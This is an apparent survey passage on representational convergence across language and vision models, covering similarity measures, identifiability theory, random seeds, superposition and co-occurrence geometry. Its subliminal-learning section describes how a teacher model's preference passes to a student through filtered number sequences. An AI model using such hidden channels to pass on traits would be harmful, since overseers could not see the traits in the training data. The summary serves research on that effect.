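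Shi and colleagues arrange the tests of agreement by strength, in what mathematicians call a lattice. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. In order of increasing strength, the tests require two models to share each input's ten nearest neighbours, each input's full ranking of all the others, the order of all distances in the space, and the distances themselves. Spanning trees lie on a side branch because the order of all distances determines them, but they neither determine the ten nearest neighbours nor follow from them. The Platonic hypothesis in its original form predicts agreement on the strongest tests, while the main evidence for it comes from some of the weakest.

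Two models could rank all distances in the same order even if one stretched long distances more than short ones. To test whether such stretching explained the mismatch, Shi and colleagues fitted a curve that could bend but never reverse the order. In typical pairs, the curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did. The vision and language models therefore differ in which things they place closer together, not just in how they scale the distances.

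Measured alignment also depends on the number of inputs. According to *Back into Plato's Cave*, alignment between vision and language models degrades substantially when the test set grows from about a thousand samples to millions, and the remaining alignment is coarse. Part of the reason is that comparing each input's ten nearest neighbours is a finer test in a larger set. If the number of neighbours grows with the set, to 10,000 in a million, alignment does not collapse.

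Shi and colleagues observed the same effect on a smaller scale. As the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap of the ten nearest neighbours in 15 pairs of vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance overlap fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the observed overlap went from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the earlier agreement was accidental, but it does mean that the agreement is rough. A vision model and a language model may both place a picture of a terrier among the dogs, yet differ almost entirely on which pictures are closest to it.

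The decline was slower for ten pairs of vision models. There was almost no decline for four pairs of small language models, each made up of two copies of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Models of the same kind can evidently agree on finer distinctions than a vision model and a language model do.

### Where two language models agree

Wu and Khosla compare 16 language models with one another, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Eight are encoders such as BERT, which process a whole sentence in both directions and do not write text the way chat systems do. The other eight, which process text from left to right, are two versions of GPT-2, three Llama models, two Qwen models and Mistral-7B. Of the 120 possible pairs, 64 combine an encoder with a left-to-right model, so averages over all pairs may underestimate the agreement between two modern chat models.

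Ordinary RSA mostly reflects how much models agree about sentences that are far apart. Neighbourhood-weighted RSA tests whether they agree as much about sentences that are close together. It ranks all the distances once, then computes the correlation using only pairs in which one sentence is among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the models. Enlarging the neighbourhoods to include every sentence gives ordinary RSA, so local and global agreement are on the same scale.

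On 10,000 web sentences, the correlation was about 0.10 when each neighbourhood contained the closest 50 sentences. It rose to 0.31 for the closest 2,000 and to about 0.53 for the whole set. A second collection of web sentences gave similar results, and a set of 2,000 short sentences showed the same pattern with lower correlations. Two language models may therefore both separate sports reports from recipes but disagree on which of two recipes is closer to a third.

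Part of this gap may come from the method. Close pairs cover a narrow range of distances, so small disagreements lower the correlation more. The measure also includes pairs that only one model places close together, which lower it further. Wu and Khosla's simulations show that the score can also fall as neighbourhoods widen, so the definition does not guarantee a rise, but 0.53 still does not mean five times as much agreement as 0.10.

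Wu and Khosla explain that their result is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' evidence for local agreement because the two groups asked different questions. Wu and Khosla compared short and long distances within the same pairs of models, whereas Gröger and colleagues tested which kind of agreement grows with capability. For example, two weak models might score 0.05 locally and 0.50 globally, and two strong models 0.10 and 0.50. Global agreement is higher in both pairs, but only local agreement grows with capability.

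Wu and Khosla also formed groups of sentences that shared a particular property. For each type of group, they used a language model to write 150 groups of 50 sentences, then computed ordinary RSA within each group.

| What the sentences in a group share | What varies | Mean RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Task or correct answer | Phrasing | 0.52 |
| Meaning | Wording and grammar | 0.50 |
| Context | The sentence within that context | 0.46 |
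| Relations between the things mentioned | Which things they are | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |

For comparison, sentences from different groups had a mean RSA of 0.48. Most groups have a similar value, so the models' agreement does not depend only on large differences of topic. This is compatible with the models' weak agreement on neighbours, because two sentences with the same meaning may be far apart in a model's space.

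The models' agreement score is 0.50 when all 50 sentences mean the same thing and differ only in wording, grammar or style. It drops to 0.33 when all 50 have the same grammatical form and differ mainly in content. The overall figure may therefore exaggerate how far models agree on content alone. However, the sentences are artificial, and the researchers checked only ten examples of each type by hand.

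### Which changes of meaning matter

Wu and Khosla use a method they call counterfactual RSA to test which properties of the sentences the models are responding to, since a high score alone does not show this. In model A, they measure the distances between the original sentences. In model B, they measure the distance from each original sentence to altered versions of the others, then correlate the two sets of distances. If the score is hardly lower than it was with unaltered sentences, the agreement did not depend on the properties they altered.

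Swapping the people in "The president advised the doctor" reverses who advised whom, but such swaps barely affected the score. Rearranging clauses or reversing the order of two sentences in a short story also had little effect. For these inputs, the models seem to agree mostly because they respond to the same words. Averaging hidden states over each sentence may partly explain this, because it can hide who did what to whom.

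Changing the logic of a sentence had a much larger effect. RSA fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when sentences were changed in this way, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Procrustes and linear prediction also fell most for this type of change. The change replaces words as well as reversing the meaning, so the new words could account for part of the fall. Wu and Khosla argue that they don't fully explain it, because the effect is smallest in the first layer, which is closest to the words, and grows through the middle of the network. They acknowledge that their experiment can't isolate the cause.

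Severely disrupting word order reduces agreement between models. RSA fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when it received the original words in random order. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones, so the sensitivity to order must develop in later layers.

In a further test, both models received the same unusual text. RSA was 0.38 for lists of real words without sentence structure, 0.34 for sentences with invented words replacing the content words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Natural sentences usually score around 0.5 in these experiments, so a large part of the agreement may have little to do with meaning. It could reflect spelling or length, because the invented words resembled the real ones in both. Natural sentences outscored the word lists by more in later layers than in the first, which suggests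 that the models also share something specific to meaningful language. All the sentences were in English, so these proportions may not hold for other languages.

### Untrained networks and failed questions

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained models resembled one another less than untrained ones did. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The mean similarity (CKA) over the 91 pairs of models was 0.612, compared with 0.864 for networks of the same designs with random weights. If training leads models towards a shared picture of reality, the trained models should have been more alike than the untrained ones.

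These scores are uncalibrated, and untrained networks might have a higher chance level because they spread their variance over more directions. But untrained networks also score higher on overlap of the five nearest neighbours, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained ones. The chance level for this overlap is below 1%, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Usama and Chang conclude that a common architecture makes networks similar from the start and that training drives them apart. But the similarity between untrained networks may reflect only surface features of the text, because similarities among inputs carry over into the networks' representations, as Cui and colleagues described. Training could replace this large surface similarity with a smaller one based on meaning, and a single score cannot distinguish the two. A high CKA between two trained models is therefore weak evidence of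 shared learning unless it exceeds the score of untrained networks on the same inputs.

The second surprise is that the models' representations were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 questions that at most four of the 14 models answered correctly, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten answered correctly. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters hardly changed these figures. The difference was larger for four models without instruction tuning, whose CKA was 0.962 on questions that none of them solved and 0.827 on those that all four solved.

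The pattern varied by subject. Agreement was clearly higher on hard questions than on easy ones in science and popular misconceptions, but the difference was only 0.007 in common sense. In mathematics, agreement was lower on hard questions (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic must work alike because it permits few correct methods, while other subjects permit many. They also found, in six models, that attention was spread more evenly over the text of hard questions. This could make the hidden states of different models more alike, but the evidence is only correlational. Whatever the cause, agreement between models is not a reliable sign that they have represented something correctly.

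Usama and Chang also divided each network at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. The mean CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models process questions similarly but diverge when they produce answers. The size of the drop in CKA is uncertain, because another comparison in the same study gives 0.917 for deep layers. CKA in the study evidently depends heavily on which layers and questions are compared, so the 0.612 for all 800 questions is not comparable with the higher scores for subsets.

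The last experiment tested whether models use the information they share. Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed from the hidden states the directions that the classifier relied on, and only 1.5% of the answers changed.

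The 1.5% figure comes from the five questions that all 14 models had answered correctly. That gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one answer. A broader test gave each of eight models 60 to 100 questions that at least ten models had answered correctly. In that test, removing the directions changed 5.5% of answers on average, and between 3% and 7% for individual models.

The small effect is therefore credible, but it applies to a direction that represents how easy a question is, and a model may represent this without using it to find the answer. Directions for other concepts, such as dogs, negation or formality, could be common to many models and still strongly influence what each of them writes.

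## Random initialisation and model size

A language model starts training with random weights. Two models with the same design and training text but different random seeds start with different weights and usually process the text in a different order. They end up with different semantic spaces because training rewards only the right probabilities for the next token, and many spaces produce the same probabilities. Size also matters because a wider model has more directions in which to store concepts.

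### The freedom that training leaves

Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace every final hidden state $h$ with $Ah$, and replace every output vector $u$ with $A^{-\top}u$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $A$. Every logit, the inner product of the two, stays the same:

$$(Ah)^{\top}(A^{-\top}u) = h^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}u = h^{\top}u$$

Suppose two texts have the hidden states $h_1=(1,1)$ and $h_2=(1,0)$, and a token has the output vector $u=(1,1)$. Its logits are 2 and 1. Multiplying the hidden states by $A=\text{diag}(1,3)$ and the output vector by $A^{-1}$ gives $(1,3)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,\tfrac13)$. The logits are still 2 and 1, so the two versions can't be distinguished by their output. But the distance between the hidden states has grown from 1 to 3, and their cosine has fallen from 0.71 to 0.32.

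Real models have less freedom than this because most normalise the final hidden state before computing the logits. A common method first divides the state by the root mean square of its entries, which gives all states the same length and so places them on a sphere. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. A linear map that keeps a large and varied set of states on the sphere can only rotate or reflect it, so only the gains can stretch the states. Researchers can avoid this stretching by comparing the states before the model applies the gains.

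Normalisation discards the length of the original state, so one run could also make a particular state ten times longer than another run does without affecting any probability. This would change straight-line distances between the original states, but not cosines.

Training narrows the choice further, because developers usually add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the squared weights that produce one coordinate of $h$ add up to 1, as do the squares of that coordinate's entries in the output vectors. Together they contribute 2 to the penalty. Tripling the coordinate and dividing the output entries by three would raise this to $9+\tfrac19$, or about 9.1, so training favours keeping the two sums equal. That may be why Shi and colleagues' small linear networks agreed on distances only when training included such a penalty. A rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so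 the penalty does not favour one rotation over another.

### What identical outputs guarantee

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that if two models of equal width give the same probabilities after every text, a single invertible matrix turns the final hidden states of one into those of the other.

The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ cancels the sum in the softmax function, so the logarithm of their ratio is $(u_a-u_b)^{\top}h$. If the second model, with vectors $u'$ and $h'$, gives the same probabilities, then

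$$(u'_a-u'_b)^{\top}h' = (u_a-u_b)^{\top}h$$

For hidden states with $d$ coordinates, choose $d$ pairs of tokens and write their differences as the columns of two matrices, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. The $d$ equations become $L'^{\top}h'=L^{\top}h$, and therefore

$$h' = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}h$$

The matrix in front of $h$ depends only on the output vectors, so it is the same for every text. The last step works only if $L$ and $L'$ are invertible, which requires the output vectors to differ from one another in every direction of the space. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. A model can meet this condition only if it has more tokens than coordinates, and language models typically have tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand coordinates.

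The two-number model from the first section fails this condition because its three output vectors lie on one line. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to such cases and to models of different widths. In their version, the linear relation holds only for the part of the hidden state that can affect the logits, and the rest can differ in any way between the two models. They call the number of dimensions that can affect the logits the effective complexity, which is always the same for models with identical outputs. In the two-number model it is 1, since only the species coordinate affects the output. A model with a single coordinate, −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, would give the same probabilities.

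Some regularities carry over between models with identical outputs, and others may not. Suppose that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" among one model's output vectors. The log ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is then proportional to that of "lucky" and "luckiest" after every text. A second model with the same outputs has the same ratios, but its steps need to be parallel only in the part that affects the logits.

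Marconato and colleagues also studied how hidden states change when a question follows a text. In some models, adding "Is the text written in English?" after a text may transform the hidden state by a linear map plus a constant, at least for the tokens that matter to the answer. They proved that, under certain conditions, if one model has this property, so does every model with the same outputs. Linear structure that many models share could therefore come from regularities in their training text.

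Actual models don't meet the main assumption, though. Marconato and colleagues note that two models would have identical outputs if both reproduced the true distribution of text exactly, but a model of limited width may not be able to do this. Softmax also prevents an exact match because it gives every token some probability, while some sequences never occur in real text. Their theorem requires the models to share a vocabulary, and neither theorem covers hidden states in earlier layers.

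Roeder and colleagues tested their prediction on the four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences and a measure based on canonical correlation. Between models, a linear map related the final hidden states much more closely than those from three earlier layers. In a separate experiment, they trained networks to match the top and bottom halves of images. The similarity between runs rose as they widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units. The vectors they compared always had 64 coordinates, so the rise wasn't due to the higher similarity scores that longer vectors can get by chance.

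### Why nearly identical outputs are not enough

Two training runs never have exactly the same outputs, so it matters whether the guarantee still holds approximately when they come close. The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. Tokens with very low probability under $p$ add almost nothing to the sum, even if their probability under $q$ is a thousand times smaller.

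Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) used this property in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* to prove that the guarantee can fail completely. One model could have output vectors arranged around a circle, with each text's hidden state close to the output vector of its most likely next token. A second model could have the tokens in different places around the circle, with the hidden states moved to match. The most likely token after every text is the same in both models, but the second and third most likely tokens differ. As the output vectors get longer, the most likely token takes nearly all the probability, so these differences have almost no effect on the KL divergence, while the hidden states stay where they are.

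In a simulation of this kind, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of hidden states, which would be 1 for a perfect linear relation, never rose above about 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues also found rearranged clusters in real image classifiers. They trained the same network twice on a standard set of small photographs, with hidden states of only two numbers. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. The example shows that equally good models can have different geometries, but the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, which is too large to show the same for models with nearly identical outputs.

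Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between outputs, which restores the guarantee that models with similar outputs have similar representations. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count too. If two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other on this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale where 1 means unrelated, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the width. For a width of 4,096, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00012. Even the image classifiers, with a width of two, were too far apart for the bound to apply.

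The theory therefore allows two good language models to have very different spaces, particularly since only a few next tokens are plausible after many texts. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such spaces. In small experiments with 20 seeds per size, Nielsen and colleagues found that networks with wider hidden layers had closer outputs and more similar representations. Shi and colleagues' comparison of copies of Pythia-410M is also reassuring, since overlap between copies with different seeds barely fell as the number of inputs grew.

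### Language models trained with different seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the outputs of such copies throughout training. They used Pythia models, which come with saved copies from many stages of training. For each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, they compared five seeds on 4,662 tokens of ordinary text. They define convergence as the negative of the average KL divergence between two seeds $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

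$$\text{conv} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta'})\right]$$

A value closer to zero means the runs agree more. The measure uses only probabilities, so it does not show whether the runs have similar hidden states.

Agreement between seeds does not increase steadily. It goes through four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
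| 0 to about 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly the same probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | The models begin to use context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | The models use longer contexts better |

The average error on real text falls throughout training, so in the third phase the runs predict the text better even as their predictions diverge from one another. Models can apparently start using context in many different ways, whereas they all learn the same token frequencies. The last phase begins at about the time the models learn to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that this ability may stabilise training, but their only evidence is the coincidence in timing.

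Larger models reconverge faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverge and finish with about the same agreement they had at the start, when every token was almost equally likely. The slow final phase also appears in BERT-style models and in a test where the model picks the grammatical sentence from a pair. Even the largest model in the main comparison is tiny by current standards, so we can't tell from these results how much two copies of a modern chat model trained from different random seeds would differ.

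Agreement varies greatly between words. By the end of training, models trained from different seeds agree well when the next token is common, but when it is rare they agree less than they did before training. They also agree more on function words, such as "the", "she" and "of", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words tend to be common, so Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included both frequency and part of speech, which supported the same conclusions.

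This contrast matters for emphasis because content words name most concepts. A change of seed alone can apparently shift the probabilities where the next word determines the topic. But it doesn't necessarily produce a lasting preference for particular concepts. One seed might favour "river" over "lake" after one sentence and "lake" over "river" after the next, which would lower agreement between seeds but leave both words equally salient overall. The seeds also change both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the study can't separate their effects.

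### How width limits clean directions

In a narrow model, only some concepts can have their own direction, and the rest must share directions through superposition. A model with one coordinate and two concepts, A and B, is enough to show when sharing is worthwhile.

Each concept has strength 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise. A is present in a share $p_A$ of texts and B in a share $p_B$, independently of each other. The model has to recover both strengths from the one coordinate, and each mistake costs $I_A$ or $I_B$, the importance of that concept for the task. Three arrangements are possible:

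- Store only A. The model misses B whenever it is present, at an average cost of $p_B I_B$.
- Store only B, at an average cost of $p_A I_A$.
- Store A as +1 and B as −1. They cancel out when both are present, at an average cost of $p_A p_B (I_A+I_B)$.

| Frequency of A and B | Importance of A and B | Only A | Only B | Shared | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10% | 1, 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.120 | Only A |
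| 5%, 5% | 1, 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.005 | Shared |
| 20%, 20% | 9, 1 | 0.200 | 1.800 | 0.400 | Only A |
| 5%, 5% | 9, 1 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.025 | Shared |

If the model stores only one concept, it should store the one with the larger product of frequency and importance. Storing A alone gives a lower loss than sharing the coordinate when $p_A$ is greater than $I_B/(I_A+I_B)$. Common and important concepts therefore get their own directions, rare ones share, and some get none. With a second coordinate, A and B could each have their own direction, and the loss would be zero.

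The best arrangement changes abruptly when frequency or importance crosses the threshold. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Olah and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small trained networks and ran experiments on such sudden changes, which they call phase changes.

If large language models behave the same way, a small and a large model trained on the same text should both represent common concepts clearly and differ mainly on rare ones. The small model would omit some rare concepts or mix them with others. When several arrangements work about equally well, the random seed may also determine which concepts share a direction. This prediction extrapolates from one coordinate to thousands, and a real model can use its many layers to separate concepts that overlap.

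### What different sizes of one model share

Much of the geometry stays the same when model size changes. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared token embeddings and output vectors within three model families: four sizes of GPT-2, five Llama 3 models and three sizes of Gemma 2. They computed the cosine between every two of the same 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the results across models. This is RSA with an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation. The correlations were high for most pairs of models within a family, even though the models had different widths.

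The two exceptions were Gemma 2, which had low correlations across its sizes, and the larger Llama 3 models, which had high correlations for their output vectors but low ones for their token embeddings. The larger Llama 3 models store separate vectors for input and output, while the smaller ones use the same vectors for both. The identifiability theorems may explain the gap between the two correlations in the larger models, since they constrain output vectors directly, whereas later layers can compensate for a different arrangement of token embeddings. This would not account for Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for both, and Lee and colleagues leave both exceptions unexplained.

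The GPT-2 result is better evidence of convergence than the Llama result. Meta made its 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models partly by pruning the 8-billion-parameter one, so they did not start from independent random weights. In both families, the models of different sizes also share a tokenizer and probably most of their training data.

Lee and colleagues compared local geometry by writing each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours. The weights were very similar across models for most tokens, but not at all similar for a few. Lee and colleagues suspect that these few tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", hardly occurred in the training data, so their vectors are still close to their random starting values. If so, the initial weights almost entirely determine where these tokens lie.

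Lee and colleagues then tested whether the shared geometry has practical consequences. They fitted a linear map between two models using 100,000 pairs of output vectors, and used it to convert steering directions from one model to the other. In most cases, directions from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models changed the 8-billion-parameter model's answers much as its own directions did. The behaviours included refusing requests, flattering the user and preferring short-term rewards. Directions against toxic language also transferred between most sizes of GPT-2. The map was fitted to output vectors alone but worked in the middle layers, so the correspondence between the models must extend well beyond the final step.

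### Subliminal learning

If initial weights shape how concepts relate to one another inside a model, a small change to the weights should have different side effects in models that started from different weights. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, offers a way to test this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher instructs one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. The researcher discards every answer that contains anything but numbers, then trains another copy, the student, on the remaining answers without the instruction to love cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student may say "cat" much more often than before.

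Cloud and colleagues found this effect in versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. It mostly did not occur when the teacher and student came from different base models. Their explanation is that if both start from the same weights, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's change. Learning to produce the teacher's numbers then also gives the student some of the teacher's preference for cats. In a student that starts from different weights, learning to produce the same numbers need not affect its preference for cats.

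Several later experiments support this account:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.
- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. It could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.
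- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) did find transfer from Qwen to Llama, but the Llama student named cats in only a few percent of its answers. A Qwen student trained on the same million sequences named them in 57 to 80%.

Two copies of one base model share both their initial weights and their entire pretraining, so these comparisons can't show which of the two matters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated them by using small models whose developers had varied the initial weights and the data independently. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was, and the median gain among those students.

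| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
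| OLMo: different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every case, so transfer does not require shared initial weights. In Pythia, sharing initial weights helped considerably more than sharing a data order. In OLMo, it made no clear difference, perhaps because training on different data moves two models further from their common starting point than training on the same data in a different order. The medians are only a rough measure of transfer, since they leave out the unsuccessful students and Tang and colleagues designed the test to detect transfer, not to measure its size. But the gap between identical models and all other pairs is large in both families.

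Part of the effect in small models may come from simple links between particular numbers and animals. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping how often each number appeared overall but no other pattern. The random numbers produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo. If two models shared some of these links, a preference could pass between them despite their different weights.

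A failed transfer is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the effect is fragile even between identical models. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under its default instructions, and in one setting it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions but 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set, although Tang and colleagues obtained it in Pythia by training all the weights. Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning in Nief and colleagues' experiments, so when a Llama student learns little from a Qwen teacher, the mismatch in weights may not be the only reason.

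## Training data

Two copies of a model with different random seeds start from unrelated weights, so anything their semantic spaces have in common must come from the text, the design or the training method. Much of the arrangement of words in a model follows from counts of which words appear near each other in the text, and researchers can sometimes calculate it from those counts without training a language model.

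### From counts to vectors

A model that predicts text should make similar predictions after words that have similar continuations. For example, "snow" should become more likely after both "ski" and "sledge", and "sunscreen" less likely. Because logits are inner products, the simplest way to raise and lower the same logits after both words is to represent the words with similar vectors. "Ski" and "sledge" don't need to occur together for this to happen, as long as they occur in similar contexts.

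Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of all counted word pairs that combine $i$ with $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the overall shares of the two words. Suppose a tiny corpus yields 88 pairs, each combining one of four words with "winter" or "summer":

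| Word | Pairs with "winter" | Pairs with "summer" | PMI with "winter" | PMI with "summer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ski | 30 | 10 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| sledge | 3 | 1 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| beach | 10 | 30 | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| sandals | 1 | 3 | −0.69 | 0.41 |

"Winter" appears in half of all pairs, so by chance it would appear in 20 of the 40 pairs with "ski". It appears in 30, or 1.5 times as many, so the PMI of "ski" and "winter" is the natural logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.41. "Ski" is ten times as common as "sledge", but their PMI values are identical. If we use each word's two PMI values as coordinates, the cosine is 1 between "ski" and "sledge" and −0.87 between "ski" and "beach".

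A real table has tens of thousands of columns, and word vectors usually have far fewer coordinates. Word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one fixed vector per word, pulls the vectors of co-occurring words together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with enough coordinates, its best solution makes the inner products equal to PMI, up to a constant. With fewer coordinates, the vectors can keep only the strongest patterns in the table. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, calculate these patterns from a close relative of PMI:

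$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \text{PMI}(i,j)$$

In the example, $M$ is 0.40 where PMI is 0.41, and −0.67 where PMI is −0.69. Unlike PMI, $M$ stays finite for words that never occur together. The coordinates of the word vectors are the leading eigenvectors of $M$ (its main independent patterns), each multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. The size of the eigenvalue is the strength of the pattern.

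The link to language models is simplest for a model that can use only the previous word $i$. Its best probability for the next word $j$ is $P_{ij}/P_i$, with $P_{ij}$ computed from adjacent words only, and the logarithm of this is $\text{PMI}(i,j)+\log P_j$. The logit therefore combines the association between the two words with a term for how common the next word is. Strength of association, one of the four measures of salience, has the same form as PMI, with the cue in place of $i$. Co-occurrence in the training text can therefore affect both a model's geometry and its emphasis. But a modern model uses all the preceding text, so pair counts determine only part of what it has to predict.

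### Circles for months and curves for years

Some groups of words co-occur in a regular pattern. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January is associated with February about as strongly as July is with August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount barely changes the strength of their association.

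Four seasons are enough to show why this produces a circle. Suppose each season has a PMI of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. Word vectors should reproduce these values as inner products, and the following do so exactly:

| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| winter | (1, 0) |
| spring | (0, 1) |
| summer | (−1, 0) |
| autumn | (0, −1) |

The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the counts contain only pairs of words. For the twelve months, numbered $m = 0$ to 11, the same calculation gives

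$$w_m = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}}\left[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \dots\right]$$

The numbers $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the interval grows. When it falls smoothly, $\lambda_1$ is the largest, so the first two coordinates form a wide circle. The next two complete two cycles per year and bend the circle into a saddle shape.

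How often two years appear together also depends on the interval between them, but years don't wrap around. Their vectors form an open curve in date order, with ripples from the faster waves. A linear formula can recover the date from these vectors because a sum of a few waves can approximate a straight line. The curve for Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles cover them that those years don't follow the general pattern.

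Karkada and colleagues then removed the evidence that seemed to produce the circle by setting every co-occurrence between two months to its chance value. When they recalculated the vectors with 1,000 coordinates, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so these words fix the order of the months indirectly. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

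This result means that two training corpora can share few sentences and still produce the same geometry. It also suggests that models might differ in which words they place near each month. A model trained mostly on text from the southern hemisphere would presumably place "beach" closer to January, but its months would still form a circle.

The circle doesn't require much text either. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reproduced it from 17 million words of Wikipedia, less than a hundredth of the 2.7 billion that Karkada and colleagues used. The interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for example, the co-occurrence of two chords stays roughly the same when both move up or down in pitch by the same amount.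 The positions the theory predicted for 24 chords had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the vectors computed from the counts.

### From word vectors to large models

The proofs apply only to fixed word vectors, but experiments have found similar shapes in larger models. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, short prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The hidden states of the months formed a circle, and those of the years formed an ordered curve. The largest patterns among the US states varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts for places whose co-occurrence depends on the distance between them.

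Some features of these hidden states had other causes. Gemma tokenises years digit by digit, so the states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unusually similar. The strongest pattern among the states reflected whether a name had two tokens, as in "New York", and the researchers left it out. When the prompt was only the month's name, "May" lay away from the circle, probably because it is also a verb. It moved towards its place on the circle when the prompt made clear that it was a month. A theory based on pair counts alone can't explain that shift, because the counts are the same for both prompts.

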